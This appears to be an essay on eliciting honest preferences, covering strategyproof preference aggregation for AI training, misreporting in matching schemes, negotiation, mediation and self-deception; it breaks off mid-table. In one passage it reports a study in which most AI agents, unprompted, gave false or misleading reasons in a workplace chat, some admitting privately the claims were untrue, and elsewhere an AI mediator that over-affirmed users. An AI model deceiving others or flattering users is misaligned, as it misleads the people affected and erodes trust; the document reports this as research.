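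One of their examples has two labelers and two options, scored on two features that we can call brevity and warmth. The first labeler cares only about brevity, and the second only about warmth. Option A scores ½ on both features, while option B scores ¾ on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both labelers are honest, A wins by a total of 1 to ¾. If the first labeler pretends to dislike warmth as much as the second likes it, their views on warmth cancel out and B wins. The first labeler's reward rises from ½ to ¾, and the second's falls from ½ to 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with a method of this kind, a single strategic labeler can in the worst case make the result almost arbitrarily bad by claiming a strong view about a feature that nobody cares about.

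A fully strategyproof method would stop this, but at a price. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any such method falls short of the best possible average reward by at least (k − 1)/k on their scale, and achieves at most 1/k of it. With ten labelers, that is a tenth, however many comparisons they make. The proof treats the options as candidates in an election. By Gibbard's theorem and a closely related one of Mark Satterthwaite's, a strategyproof method must either always follow one labeler or always choose between the same two options. The other nine labelers may want the opposite of what the first one wants, and the two options may be almost worthless to everyone. (With one labeler the bound is 1, so nothing need be lost, as one would expect from the single-principal game.)

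Their own algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, gives up a little honesty to avoid most of this loss. For each labeler separately, it finds the weights that make her answers most likely (the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE), with a margin of error. It then takes the median weight for each feature, much as the assistant did with the heating. Because the margins of error allow many possible medians, it chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across them.

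If we ignore constants and logarithms, a labeler can gain at most about κ√(d/n) by lying, where κ is smaller if her comparisons cover the possible policies well. Halving the possible gain therefore takes four times as many comparisons. If all the labelers answer honestly, the policy falls short of the best one by about √(d/k) + κ\*k√(d/n), where κ\* measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. As more labelers join, the first term shrinks but the second grows, so a larger group needs more comparisons from each member.

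The algorithm avoids the impossibility result by assuming that the system can adjust every feature independently. This is roughly true of heating in separate rooms, but much less true of written answers, which can't be made shorter and more thorough at the same time. It is false in the example of brevity and warmth, where the only briefer option has no warmth.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use a different method to get exact strategyproofness. They also assume that people's utilities are weighted sums of features, but they settle each query by a vote that counts only which answer a person prefers, not how strongly, so exaggerating has no effect. One version picks a person at random for each query and answers as that person would. A developer can build this lottery into a single model whose varied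 answers match it on average. Wojtowicz and colleagues find that ordinary pooled RLHF approaches a rule of this kind if labelers choose without error and the training queries resemble those the model receives in use. The result applies to a model that varies its answers in line with the votes and may not hold for one that always picks the top-scoring answer.

This does not contradict the impossibility result, because the random lottery can also do very badly. It does worst when a few people feel strongly about something and a large majority leans slightly the other way, as would happen if Carla is ill and her housemates merely like fresh air. However, when Wojtowicz and colleagues examined real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers (the last from 2,387 people), they found that the lottery lost only a limited part of the achievable welfare.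 But they inferred the strength of people's preferences from choices between options that somebody else had described, and those choices would probably not reveal a need that people were hiding.

### People who lie when it cannot help them

People often misreport even when honesty is in their interest, contrary to what all of these designs assume. Many school and job placement schemes use *deferred acceptance*. Applicants rank the places they want, and a computer applies to each applicant's first choice. Each place provisionally keeps the candidates it ranks highest and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. This repeats until no rejected applicant has any choices left. An applicant loses nothing by putting a long shot first, because a rejection there doesn't hurt her chances anywhere else. So honest ranking is a dominant strategy for applicants, which means no other ranking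 can get them a better result.

Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer studied applicants to graduate psychology programmes in Israel, which fill their places this way. Applicants could rank the same programme separately with and without funding. Many ranked the unfunded version higher or left out the funded one, although the money came with no conditions. They probably didn't prefer to go without it. They may have thought that asking for less would make them more welcome, much as Tom thinks that complaining would make him look difficult. This kind of misreporting was more common among weaker applicants.

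One might suspect that people simply don't understand the rules. Parco and Murphy (2012), in *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, tested this with 40 students, half of them buyers and half sellers, over 50 rounds of sealed offers. In each round, a buyer and a seller privately learned what an object was worth to them, and they traded if the buyer's offer was at least as high as the seller's. A bonus for trading made honesty the best policy. An earlier experiment with the same bonus had described it in a way that took some algebra to see through, so Parco and Murphy told the students outright what they would earn:

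buyer's earnings = buyer's value − seller's offer

seller's earnings = buyer's offer − seller's value

Your own offer decides whether you trade, but not the price. If a seller's object is worth 40 to her and the buyer offers 80, she earns 40 whether she asked for 40 or 60. If the buyer offers 50, she earns 10 by asking for 40 and nothing by asking for 60.

| Offers shaded by more than 5 units | Buyers | Sellers |
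|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 67.9% | 81.2% |
| Bonus, with earnings spelled out | 44.9% | 40.5% |

The clearer instructions helped, and people improved with practice, but over 40% of offers were still substantially shaded. The buyers' figure overstates their mistakes, because no seller's value was above 100. A buyer with a value of 150 could safely offer 110, and some seem to have done this to keep the sellers' earnings down. This explanation doesn't apply to the sellers. Parco and Murphy suggest that people may have an ingrained habit of bargaining strategically, which is plausible, since it works in most real bargaining. Such a habit would also affect what people tell a perfectly loyal assistant. Someone who has spent years asking employers for more than she expects to get may not stop when she talks to software that is on her side.

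The economist Shengwu Li proposed designing procedures for people who can't follow the usual proof that honesty is best. In an *obviously strategy-proof* procedure, at any point where someone might depart from honesty, the worst outcome she could get by staying honest is at least as good for her as the best she could get by lying. The heating median fails this test. If Carla honestly says 24, the house could end up at 18, and if she says 34, it could end up at 24. To see that lying never helps, she has to compare her two possible reports while holding everyone else's fixed.

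A change of procedure can make it obvious that honesty is the best strategy. Suppose housemates give the assistant ranked lists of bedrooms, and it draws a random order and gives each person the highest room on their list that is still free. Honesty is a dominant strategy, but an honest list may still lead to the worst room, and a false one may lead to a good room. If the housemates instead choose in person, in the same random order, each can see which rooms are left and take their favorite. Li found that people made far fewer mistakes when they chose in turn than when they handed in lists. Choosing in turn also requires less trust, because nobody has to believe that the assistant will handle a list properly. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Multi-Dimensional Allocation and the Value of Choice* (Valenzuela-Stookey, 2026) applies the idea to sharing out tasks without payments, as when a hospital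 assigns cases to doctors whose preferences it can't observe.

People could also have software report for them. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) gave preferences to two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and explained the rules of a placement scheme without saying whether honesty was best. They then asked the models to submit rankings and compared the results with earlier experiments on people.

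| Procedure | Is honesty always best? | Honest rankings by people | Honest rankings by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | About 55% | 95% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | About 70% | 87% |
| Random order, with lists | Yes | 40–60% | 99–100% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | 56–96% | Mostly 70–90% for Gemini |

The second procedure changes some deferred-acceptance results to give applicants better places, and the last lets applicants trade their priority at different places. Only the first two rows compare people and models on the same preferences and instructions. In those rows, people were more honest under the procedure that sometimes rewards lying, while the models were more honest under the one that never does.

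Incentives don't fully explain the models' behavior, though. Gemini was less honest under top trading cycles, where a lie can't help, than under the efficiency-adjusted procedure, where it can. Under several procedures, GPT-5.2 was less honest when the prompt described a job market than when it described schools or nurseries, although the rules were the same. Developers have since replaced both models with stronger ones, which may be more consistent.

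A delegate like this could spare people the mistakes they make when they try to outwit a fair procedure. But Hoshino and colleagues gave the models the preferences, and a real delegate would have to get them from a person. If Tom told it that he only minded the drive, it would submit a false list in good faith. Ruth's list would also be wrong, and neither she nor the delegate would know.

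## What negotiation research shows about hidden interests

Placement schemes collect everyone's rankings and use a computer to assign places. Negotiators decide what to reveal while the outcome is still open, and whoever they tell may use it against them. They have still found ways to learn what the other side wants, and a loyal assistant can use some of these methods.

*Getting to Yes*, a handbook by Roger Fisher and William Ury, distinguishes a negotiator's *position*, which is what they demand, from their *interest*, which is why they demand it. In its best-known example, two people in a library quarrel about a window. One wants it open for fresh air, and the other wants it shut to avoid a draught. The librarian satisfies both by opening a window in the next room.

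A position is a request made to someone who can refuse it, and it can easily hide the interest behind it. Suppose Nadia is settling her hours with Martin, the head of the branch near her home. She asks for Saturdays off because everybody understands that request, but she really needs to be able to leave at short notice if her father gets worse.

### Why revealing a priority both helps and hurts

Nadia and Martin have to agree on how many times a month she may leave at short notice, up to four, and how many of the month's four Saturdays she has off. Each permitted absence is worth 20 points to her, and each free Saturday is worth 10. Martin gets 10 points for each possible absence he doesn't allow and 20 for each Saturday she works. Each would reject a deal worth less than 30 points to them.

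| What they reveal | Absences allowed | Free Saturdays | Nadia | Martin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so they split both issues | 2 | 2 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Both reveal their priorities | 4 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Nadia reveals hers, and Martin claims to share them | 3 | 0 | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Martin also learns how little she would accept | 2 | 0 | 40 | 100 | 140 |

If both are open, Nadia gets all her absences, Martin gets all his Saturdays, and each gains 20 points over the compromise. But if only Nadia is honest, Martin can reply that absences are hardest for him too, and that he cares only half as much about Saturdays as about absences. Three absences and no free Saturdays would then seem to give them 60 points each. In fact Martin gets 90, and Nadia gets no more than the compromise would have given her. If he also finds out that she would accept 30 points, he can offer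 her two absences, and she ends up worse off than if she had said nothing.

Murnighan, Babcock and colleagues (1999) named this problem in *The Information Dilemma in Negotiations*. In their two experiments, revealing one's preferences was a disadvantage, and experienced negotiators beat novices by a wide margin, especially when the two sides were mostly dividing a fixed amount and the stakes were large.

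The danger of honesty depends on how the bargaining works. According to *Honesty pays* (van Beest, Steinel and Murnighan, 2011), people who tell the truth in two-person bargaining often do worse than liars. Van Beest and colleagues studied groups of three instead, in which any two players could share a prize and leave the third with nothing. In one version the prize was ten chips, worth €2 each to one player and €1 each to the others. The favoured player could offer a partner six chips and still make €8 from the remaining four, while the other two could offer each other only an even split. Favoured players did well only when the others knew about their advantage, yet they rarely chose to reveal it. They behaved as if they were facing one opponent, although they needed one of the other two players to choose them as a partner.

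How much detail the other side gets also matters. Nadia can say that short notice matters more to her than Saturdays without giving the number of points or mentioning her father. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) compared these levels of detail in simulated trades between copies of the same language model. When each trader saw the other's exact values instead of just a ranking, total gains fell from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum for GPT-6 Sol but rose from 72.1% to 85.6% for Claude Sonnet 5. Exact values helped some models find better trades, but they also led several models to make more counteroffers that raised their own share and shrank the total. A ranking seems safer to reveal to a capable opponent, which can find the trade without the numbers.

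### Expecting the other side to want the opposite

Many people never get as far as the dilemma, because they assume that there is no joint gain to find. Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found in two studies that most negotiators began by expecting the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Most of what they learned about possible joint gains came in the first few minutes, and those who learned early earned more than those who learned late. A substantial number failed to notice even when both sides wanted the same thing, and settled for a compromise that neither preferred. Their companion paper, *Judgment Tasks and Biases in Negotiation*, reports the same expectation in people's numerical estimates, ratings and remarks while thinking aloud. (Later research complicates this a little. People may see bargaining in general as a fight over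 a fixed amount, yet believe that their own deals left both sides about equally well off.)

People who expect the other side's interests to oppose their own are easy to deceive the way Martin deceived Nadia. In *The Misrepresentation Game* (2016), Gratch, Nazari and Johnson call his tactic the *fixed-pie lie*. The liar finds out the other side's priorities, then claims to have the same ones. They checked all 14,400 ways two people can rank five issues and found that a liar who knew the other side's ranking never did worse than an honest negotiator. When the liar had to learn the ranking by asking questions and answering the other side's in return, honesty sometimes did better.

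They then tested the lie on 75 people recruited online. Each person read a dialogue in which a counterpart discussed how to divide a basket of fruit and then made an offer. Everyone saw the same offer, but the counterpart's stated tastes varied.

| What the counterpart revealed | Accepted the offer | Fairness (out of 5) | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False tastes, matching the participant's | 88% | 3.73 | 3.15 |
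| True tastes | 58% | 2.81 | 3.04 |
| Nothing | 56% | 3.04 | 3.19 |

The honest counterpart had shown that the fruit could be worth more to both of them, then tried to keep most of the extra value. Participants had good reason to resent that, so the experiment shows that a lie can disguise a greedy offer, but it doesn't show that honesty fails when the offer is fair. The trust ratings are more worrying, because participants trusted the liar about as much as the other counterparts. An assistant bargaining for Nadia should be wary of someone who asks for her priorities and then claims to have exactly the same ones.

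### A limit that no procedure removes

Could a better procedure let both sides be honest and still complete every worthwhile deal? For a simple sale, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that it could not. A seller owns one object, and only she knows what it is worth to her. A buyer likewise knows only his own value. The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere in a continuous range. The ranges overlap, so neither person can be sure that the buyer values the object more. No procedure can then meet all four of these conditions:

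- each person does best by being honest if the other is honest;
- neither expects to do worse by taking part than by walking away;
- they trade whenever the buyer values the object more, and only then;
- nobody outside the sale puts in money.

Parco and Murphy's experiment made honesty the best policy by paying a bonus. When a seller with a value of 40 and a buyer with a value of 80 were both honest, each earned 40. The trade itself was worth only 40 in total, so the experimenters had to supply the other 40.

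Without a subsidy, some worthwhile trades have to fail. If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100, the best possible procedure completes a sale only when the buyer's value is at least £25 above the seller's. It loses about 44% of the worthwhile trades, but these have the smallest gains, so it still captures about 84% of the possible gain.

So two people bargaining at arm's length can't always remove the reason to hide a value by asking better questions or agreeing on fairer rules. Figueroa (2026) points out in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* that the theorem applies when gains from trade are uncertain. If everyone knew that the seller's value was below £60 and the buyer's above it, they could trade at £60. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* also lists results showing that the loss shrinks towards zero as the number of buyers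 and sellers grows, and that an outsider who can cover a deficit may make efficient trade possible.

### Learning priorities from a choice of packages

Martin could learn what he needs without asking Nadia anything. Negotiation teachers recommend *multiple equivalent simultaneous offers*, two or more packages that the person making them values equally. He might offer her these:

| Package | Absences allowed | Free Saturdays | Worth to Martin | Worth to Nadia |
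|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 80 | 50 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 80 | 20 |

Nadia's choice of A over B shows that two absences are worth more to her than one free Saturday. Martin would give up two absences to gain one Saturday, so he knows that she should have all the absences. He doesn't learn how much she values them, why she wants them or what she would settle for. She could hide her priority by choosing C, but she would get 60 fewer points if the packages are final.

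Medvec and Galinsky's *Putting More on the Table* (2005) recommends such offers partly because they help negotiators understand the other side's interests. Yao, Brett and colleagues (2021) also studied offers covering several issues as an indirect way to learn those interests, which is useful when people trust each other too little to ask directly.

The experimental evidence supports offering several packages better than it supports this explanation of why it works. *Multiple equivalent simultaneous offers (MESOs) reduce the negotiator dilemma* (Leonardelli, Gu and colleagues, 2019) reports six experiments comparing several packages with a single one. People who offered several got better results for themselves because the recipients thought they were more sincere about reaching agreement. The two sides also gained more in total, but Leonardelli and colleagues attribute this to a greater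 chance that one of the packages suited the recipient from the start. If Martin had offered one of his three packages at random, he would have had a one-in-three chance of starting with A. Offering all three guaranteed that A was included, which would help even if he learned nothing from her choice.

They also found that offering several packages created a stronger *anchor*, meaning that the opening offer pulled the final deal further towards the person who made it. An assistant that uses packages to learn what somebody wants may therefore influence the answer by which packages it shows.

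### What changes when a mediator hears each side alone

Nadia might tell a mediator something she would never tell Martin. She would be right to do so if the mediator could use the information without passing it on. Game theorists have worked out how a mediator can do this even with no power, money or information of their own. The idea goes back to Myerson, and Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) tested a version of it in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*.

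Two players try to agree how to share 100 points. Each is equally likely to be strong or weak and knows only their own strength. If they fail to agree, they fight over the 70 points that remain. A strong player takes all 70 from a weak one, while equals get 35 each. A weak player who admits weakness directly to a strong opponent can expect a demand for 70. A mediator can ask both players in private and follow these rules, which both of them know:

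| What the players tell the mediator | What it recommends |
|---|---|
| Both weak | 50 each |
| One strong, one weak | 70 for the strong player and 30 for the weak one, five times in eight; otherwise 50 each |
| Both strong | 50 each half the time; otherwise it refuses to mediate and they fight |

If everyone is honest and accepts the recommendations, a weak player expects 43.75 points. A weak player who claims to be strong also expects 43.75, because the fights they sometimes lose offset the larger share they sometimes win. So weak players have no reason to lie. A strong player who hears "50 each" can't tell whether the opponent is strong (a 4/7 chance) or weak (3/7). Fighting would bring 35 × 4/7 + 70 × 3/7 = 50 points on average, so the player may as well accept. The players then avoid a fight seven times in eight.

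In the laboratory, a computer played this mediator for 72 participants. Weak players admitted weakness 31% of the time when they sent messages directly to their opponents, and 57% of the time when they sent them confidentially to the mediator. Another 72 people played a version with fewer strong players and different rules for the mediator, and the rate rose from 30% to 64%. But fights were no less frequent, because too many weak players still claimed to be strong. Under the rules in the table, if even a few weak players do this, "50 each" becomes more likely to mean that the opponent is weak, so a strong player does better to reject it.

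This theory may also not extend to Nadia's kind of secret. A player's strength affects what *both* players get from a fight. Casella and colleagues note that in a very similar model, a mediator can't improve on direct talk if each player's secret is only their own cost of fighting. Nadia's priorities are closer to that kind of cost. But the game has only one thing to divide, so its mediator can't find a solution that suits both sides, as the librarian did.

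Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, tested *pre-mediation*, in which a mediator talks with one person alone before the parties meet. Thirty-eight students prepared for an imaginary dispute with flatmates about chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty spent eight to ten minutes talking with an AI system built on GPT-4o, and the other 18 talked to professional human mediators. The AI system predicted the students' preferences with a typical error of 0.61, against 0.95 for the human mediators. But the students were role-playing and had little reason to hide anything, so the result is better evidence about attentive listening than about uncovering secrets.

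The AI system also affirmed what students said in 36.6% of its messages, about twice the human mediators' rate of 18.9%. Students rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5 before and after the conversation. The average rating rose by 0.20 with the AI and fell by 0.36 with the human mediators, so the AI's students seem to have become more attached to their positions and the others more flexible. Affirmation may not be the cause, because the two kinds of conversation differed in many other ways. After Bergen and Kraus told the system to affirm less and challenge vague answers, its affirmation rate fell to 16.8% with another 22 students. Trust in the mediator still rose, but no longer by a statistically significant amount. Even when a person is completely honest, an assistant that keeps agreeing with her may harden her position while trying to find the interests behind it.

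In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) told their mediators both sides' preferences at the outset. The study had 164 people play sellers in an online dispute with an AI playing a buyer who thought the seller had sent the wrong basketball jersey. AI mediators suggested trade-offs at 38% of their opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for novice human mediators. Some evidence suggested that the AI mediators produced larger joint gains where the two sides' priorities differed most. Disputes ended without agreement 47% of the time with an AI mediator, 58% with a human mediator and 54% with none, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

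Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among the refund, the two sides' negative reviews of each other, and the apologies. Sellers stated their preferences again afterwards, and the average rank correlation between the two sets of answers was only 0.58. If this is an average over people, it is about what we would see if everyone swapped their first priority with their second and their third with their fourth. Some sellers may have changed their minds during the argument, and others may have played down what they failed to get. The payment scheme could also have distorted the first answers, because sellers earned a bonus for achieving whatever they had rated as important and so had a reason to give more points to things they expected to win. A mediator relying on the first answers would often have been working from priorities the seller no longer reported after the dispute.

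### Why people might keep secrets from their own representative

An assistant that negotiates for Nadia has to talk to people who aren't on her side, so what she tells it may reach Martin. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) shows how this can happen, using a simulation in which four employees leave their AI agents to allocate work in a company chat. Two of the employees have privately told colleagues that they won't work with a particular man because he has harassed them, but one of the two has to work with him. Their agents can read those private messages, and the agent chairing the discussion keeps asking for reasons.

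Of 140 agents running on open-weight models, 135 tried to keep their employee away from the man. Of these, 107 gave false or misleading reasons, although nobody had told them to deceive. Forty-one made claims that contradicted what they had read, such as that their employee was especially well prepared for the other task. The other 66 offered something true as if it were the real reason. In many cases, an agent noted in its private reasoning that a claim was untrue, then argued that it wasn't really a lie. The deception rarely achieved much, since only 16 of the 70 runs ended with the work properly allocated.

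Agents also gave the secret away, usually by objecting to the pairing in a channel that the man could read. The preference was disclosed by 71% of agents with no instruction about confidentiality, 29% with a general instruction not to reveal private matters, and 1% with a strong and specific instruction. All of these results come from a single scenario designed to create conflict, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often agents leak secrets elsewhere.

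How candid a person should be with her representative depends on what the representative will do with the information. Suppose Nadia can again get an arrangement worth 10 by telling the assistant about her father, or one worth 7 by keeping quiet, but now she minds only if her colleagues find out, which would make the outcome worth 12 less to her. If the chance of a leak is 29%, telling the assistant is worth 10 − 0.29 × 12, or about 6.5, so she should keep quiet. If the chance is 1%, telling the assistant is worth about 9.9, so she should tell it, even though its intentions are equally loyal in both cases. She might also object to the assistant's false excuses, because Martin would think they came from her.

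A person may even gain by misleading her representative. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between language models acting for buyers and sellers. Each agent's instructions stated how costly delay was, and these figures explained 90% of the variation that the experiment's design produced in how the two sides split the gains. A company can tell its agent that delay costs less than it really does, and Liang and Xu found that choosing this figure well could raise the company's profit. The best figure depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling. Similarly, Tom might tell his assistant that he is in no hurry to leave, hoping it will hold out for better pay. If the assistant could bluff the employer on its own, Tom would do better to tell it the truth, because it would then know when to stop bluffing.

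### What still applies when there is no opponent

Much of this doesn't apply to an assistant that only helps Nadia decide what to ask for and talks to nobody else. It gains nothing if she accepts less, so it has no reason to tell the fixed-pie lie. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem gives her no reason to hide a value from it, because the theorem is about two people whose gains come at each other's expense. The assistant also doesn't need to blur what she tells it, because it passes nothing on.

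The assistant still has to find the interest behind her position, which should be easier for it than for Martin. She has to wonder how Martin will use her answer when he asks why she wants Saturdays off, but she will probably hold back from a loyal assistant only if she wants privacy, doubts its loyalty or is guarded from an old habit of bargaining.

Packages can also help here, but because an assistant has no stake of its own, "equivalent" has to mean something different. The assistant could offer Tom two jobs that it thinks he is equally likely to get, one at the nearby branch under his present manager and one far away under someone else. He could choose the branch to protect his cover story, but if the offers are real, he would be giving up a job worth 10 for one worth 1. He may also find it easier to choose the distant job than to explain why he wants it.

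People's priorities may also drift without an opponent, and an agreeable assistant could make the drift worse. Asking Tom again after he has seen actual vacancies would show whether his answer has changed.

Most assistants will sometimes have to speak to other people, however, and then they have to separate what they know from what they may say. As Erdogan and colleagues point out, a buyer's agent needs to know that its user would pay up to $1,000, but the seller's agent should not learn this. Nadia's assistant could agree with her in advance that it may tell Martin only that "she needs to be able to leave at short notice." If he asked why, it could decline to answer instead of inventing a reason. If she still didn't want to tell it about her father, it could bargain well enough knowing only that an absence matters more to her than a Saturday.

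## Self-deceived principals

Nadia and Tom might say more if being candid were easier for them, but Ruth already believes what she tells the assistant and doesn't see that a motive is shaping her belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Richard Holton's example of someone who ignores certain evidence because it would undermine a belief she cherishes, and who readily admits this. Holton calls her wilfully ignorant, not self-deceived, because she is right about herself.

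People sometimes deceive themselves into believing things they wish were false. A jealous husband may become convinced on scant evidence that his wife is having an affair, perhaps because he fears being made a fool of more than he fears the affair. A principal might persuade herself that she is unqualified for a job because believing it spares her from applying. So an assistant shouldn't assume that the truth is always less flattering than what a self-deceived person reports.

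### How can anyone deceive themselves?

Philosophers used to model self-deception on ordinary deception, in which one person knows the truth and deliberately gets another to believe something false. This model creates two paradoxes if Ruth is both the deceiver and the deceived. In the *static paradox*, she would have to believe both that the panel is behind her request and that it isn't. In the *dynamic paradox*, she would have to trick herself without noticing, although a trick rarely works on someone who knows about it.

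Donald Davidson accepted that a self-deceived person holds both beliefs, and proposed that a boundary in the mind separates them. On this account, Ruth's belief that she dreads the panel moves her to acquire a more comfortable belief, but she never considers the two together and can't see the intention that connects them. Other philosophers went further and described the deceiving part of the mind as almost a separate agent. Critics object that these divisions serve only to solve the puzzle. Defenders can point to controversial research suggesting that people pursue some goals flexibly and unknowingly.

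Some experimental evidence suggests that people can hold both beliefs at once. In 1979, Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim played people recordings of voices, including their own, which most people dislike hearing. When listeners failed to identify their own voice, their skin often reacted as if they had recognised it. The philosopher Alfred Mele replied that this skin reaction does not amount to believing that the voice is one's own.

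*Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) describes a case that is harder to dismiss, a stroke patient who seemed unaware of anything on his left. When a target was there, he denied it much faster than he answered when there was no target at all. His speed suggested that he had noticed the target and knew there was no point in searching elsewhere. However, he is a poor model for Ruth because his denial followed brain damage.

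Mele avoids both paradoxes by giving up the comparison with ordinary deception, an argument he sets out in *Real Self-Deception* (Mele, 1998). In a later version of his account, Ruth counts as self-deceived if all of the following are true:

- her belief about the drive is false;
- she treats the evidence in a way that her motives bias, for instance by noticing every traffic jam and forgetting six easy years;
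- this bias causes the belief;
- the evidence she has supports the opposite conclusion better;
- she consciously thinks there is a significant chance that she is wrong;
- she thinks she reached the belief by careful reflection, and is mistaken about that.

None of this requires Ruth to believe that the panel is the cause or to intend to fool herself. But José Luis Bermúdez objected that a bias cannot explain why people come to believe only some of the things they want to be true. Mele answers that it depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be for the person. Suppose Josh loves a certain chocolate and would hate to learn that exploited farmers produce it. Wrongly giving it up would be a big loss to him, and wrongly trusting the maker would do him little harm, so he demands strong evidence before believing that the farmers are exploited. If he worked for a fair-trade organisation, he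 could lose his credibility by wrongly trusting the maker, and he would look harder at the same evidence. Bermúdez replies that people don't always deceive themselves, even when wrongly believing what they want would be the less harmful mistake. That is true, but people are just as selective in forming intentions to deceive themselves, and Davidson's account doesn't explain why they form them when they do.

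Critics also ask why self-deceivers behave as if they knew the truth. Ellen, for example, says she is doing well in biology but avoids looking at her test results and rushes away from her teacher. Mele thinks a suspicion that she is doing badly would be enough to explain this. On either account, then, an assistant could expect Ruth to avoid the subject of the panel. If Davidson is right, it could hope to draw out a truth she already believes in some part of her mind, but if Mele is right, she may have only a suspicion and would have to work out the rest.

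Robert Trivers and William von Hippel argue that people evolved the capacity to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. Someone who believes her own story avoids the mental strain of lying and doesn't show signs of lying, and others may punish her less if the story turns out to be false. The experiments in *Self-Deception Reduces Cognitive Load* support one step in this argument, suggesting that self-deception does lower mental effort.

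The main objection is that people are bad at detecting lies, so a sincere belief would help a deceiver little. The theory also faces a version of the static paradox. If the truth remains stored in the unconscious, as von Hippel and Trivers propose, it might produce telltale signs. Eric Funkhouser, who raises this worry, still thinks that some self-deceptions may be useful enough for evolution to have favoured them. Neil Van Leeuwen thinks the capacity is more likely a by-product of how the mind works in general. Either way, a belief that Ruth formed to convince her colleagues would not disappear when she talked to an assistant she had no need to convince.

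### Cheating on a test of one's own heart

In the best-known experiment on self-deception, reported in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in cold water for as long as they could bear. The experimenters then told them about an inborn heart condition that shortens life, and said that exercise would affect cold tolerance differently in people who had it. Some students heard that a bad heart would make them tolerate the cold for longer after exercise, and others that it would make them tolerate it for less time. The students then rode an exercise bike for a minute and repeated the test.

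Most students' tolerance changed in the direction that meant a healthy heart, although keeping an arm in cold water can't make a heart healthier. According to the Stanford University News Service, Tversky said there was evidence that people deceived themselves into believing they had not tried to influence the result. A significant minority admitted afterwards that they had tried. Their results were as favorable as the others', but they were pessimistic about their hearts because they knew they had influenced the results.

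Later studies found similar behaviour in other settings. In *Effort denial in self-deception*, women changed how much pain they tolerated when this seemed to be a good sign for their skin in later life, but their reports of how hard they had tried changed in the opposite direction. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010) ran four experiments in which people tracked a dot. In *Self-deception requires vagueness*, they argue that people need some imprecision in the situation to treat what they are doing as something that is merely happening to them. If so, Ruth would find it easier to deceive herself about how tired the drive makes her than about how long it takes. These studies test the same idea with different tasks, so they don't show whether the original result would hold up in a larger sample.

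Mele can explain the cold-water result without any intention to deceive. On his account, the students' wish for a healthy heart led them both to try to shift their tolerance and to believe that they weren't trying. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that a bias would have to do a lot to produce this result. Something in the student has to register both how long she would naturally last and how long she needs to last, because she is manufacturing the evidence as well as misreading it. That seems right, but it doesn't show that she *believes* she is faking. People adjust their balance as they walk without having beliefs about each adjustment.

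### When an action is news about oneself

Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec built a model of this behaviour called *self-signalling*. It assumes that people can't directly observe some important things about themselves, such as how brave they are, and partly infer them from what they do. An action then has two kinds of value:

V(x) = u(x, θ°) + λ × Σ v(θ) p(θ | x)

Here x is the action, and θ° is the person's actual characteristic. The first term, u, is the ordinary benefit she gets from the action. In the second term, p(θ | x) is the probability she gives each possible characteristic after seeing herself do x, and v(θ) is how good it would feel to have it. The weight λ measures how much this news matters to her. Economists call the second term *belief-based utility* because it depends on what she believes, not only on what happens to her.

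Mijović-Prelec and Prelec apply the model to statements. They divide the mind into a chooser, which decides what to say, and an interpreter, which hears it and draws conclusions. The chooser acts on a *deep belief* that the interpreter can't see. The words express a *stated belief*, from which the interpreter infers an *experienced belief* that determines how the person feels. A person attempts self-deception when the stated belief differs from the deep one, and succeeds if the experienced belief matches the stated one.

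Suppose Ruth would get coaching and a later date if she told the assistant that the panel frightens her, and that this help is worth 4 to her. She currently puts the probability that she has this fear at 0.4. Admitting it aloud would raise that to 1, and the bad news would lower her utility by λ × 0.6. She admits the fear if λ is 6, because the loss is only 3.6, but not if λ is 8, because the loss is then 4.8, even though the assistant is loyal and the help is exactly what she needs. The loss equals the value of the help when λ is about 6.7.

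This assumes that she learns nothing from denying the fear. But she also hears herself deny it, and Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe two ways she might interpret the denial. She may take her words at face value, reasoning that a frightened person would have accepted the help. Her belief that she is afraid then falls from 0.4 to 0 if she denies the fear and rises to 1 if she admits it. Compared with denying the fear, admitting it now loses her the whole of λ, so she denies it whenever λ is above 4.

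Alternatively, she may understand why she would want to deny her fear. Suppose λ is 6. If all frightened people admitted their fear, a denial would prove that the speaker was fine, so each of them would rather deny it. If they all denied it, a denial would prove nothing, and the penalty for admitting the fear would be only 3.6, less than the help's value of 4. In the stable result, one frightened person in four admits it. Of 100 people like Ruth, 40 are frightened, of whom 10 admit it and 30 deny it. The 60 who are fine also deny being frightened, so a denial lowers the probability that the speaker is frightened from 40% to 30/90, or one third. The penalty for admitting the fear is then 6 × 2/3 = 4, which equals the value of the help.

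| λ | Denial tells her nothing | She takes it at face value | She sees through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Admits | Admits | Admits |
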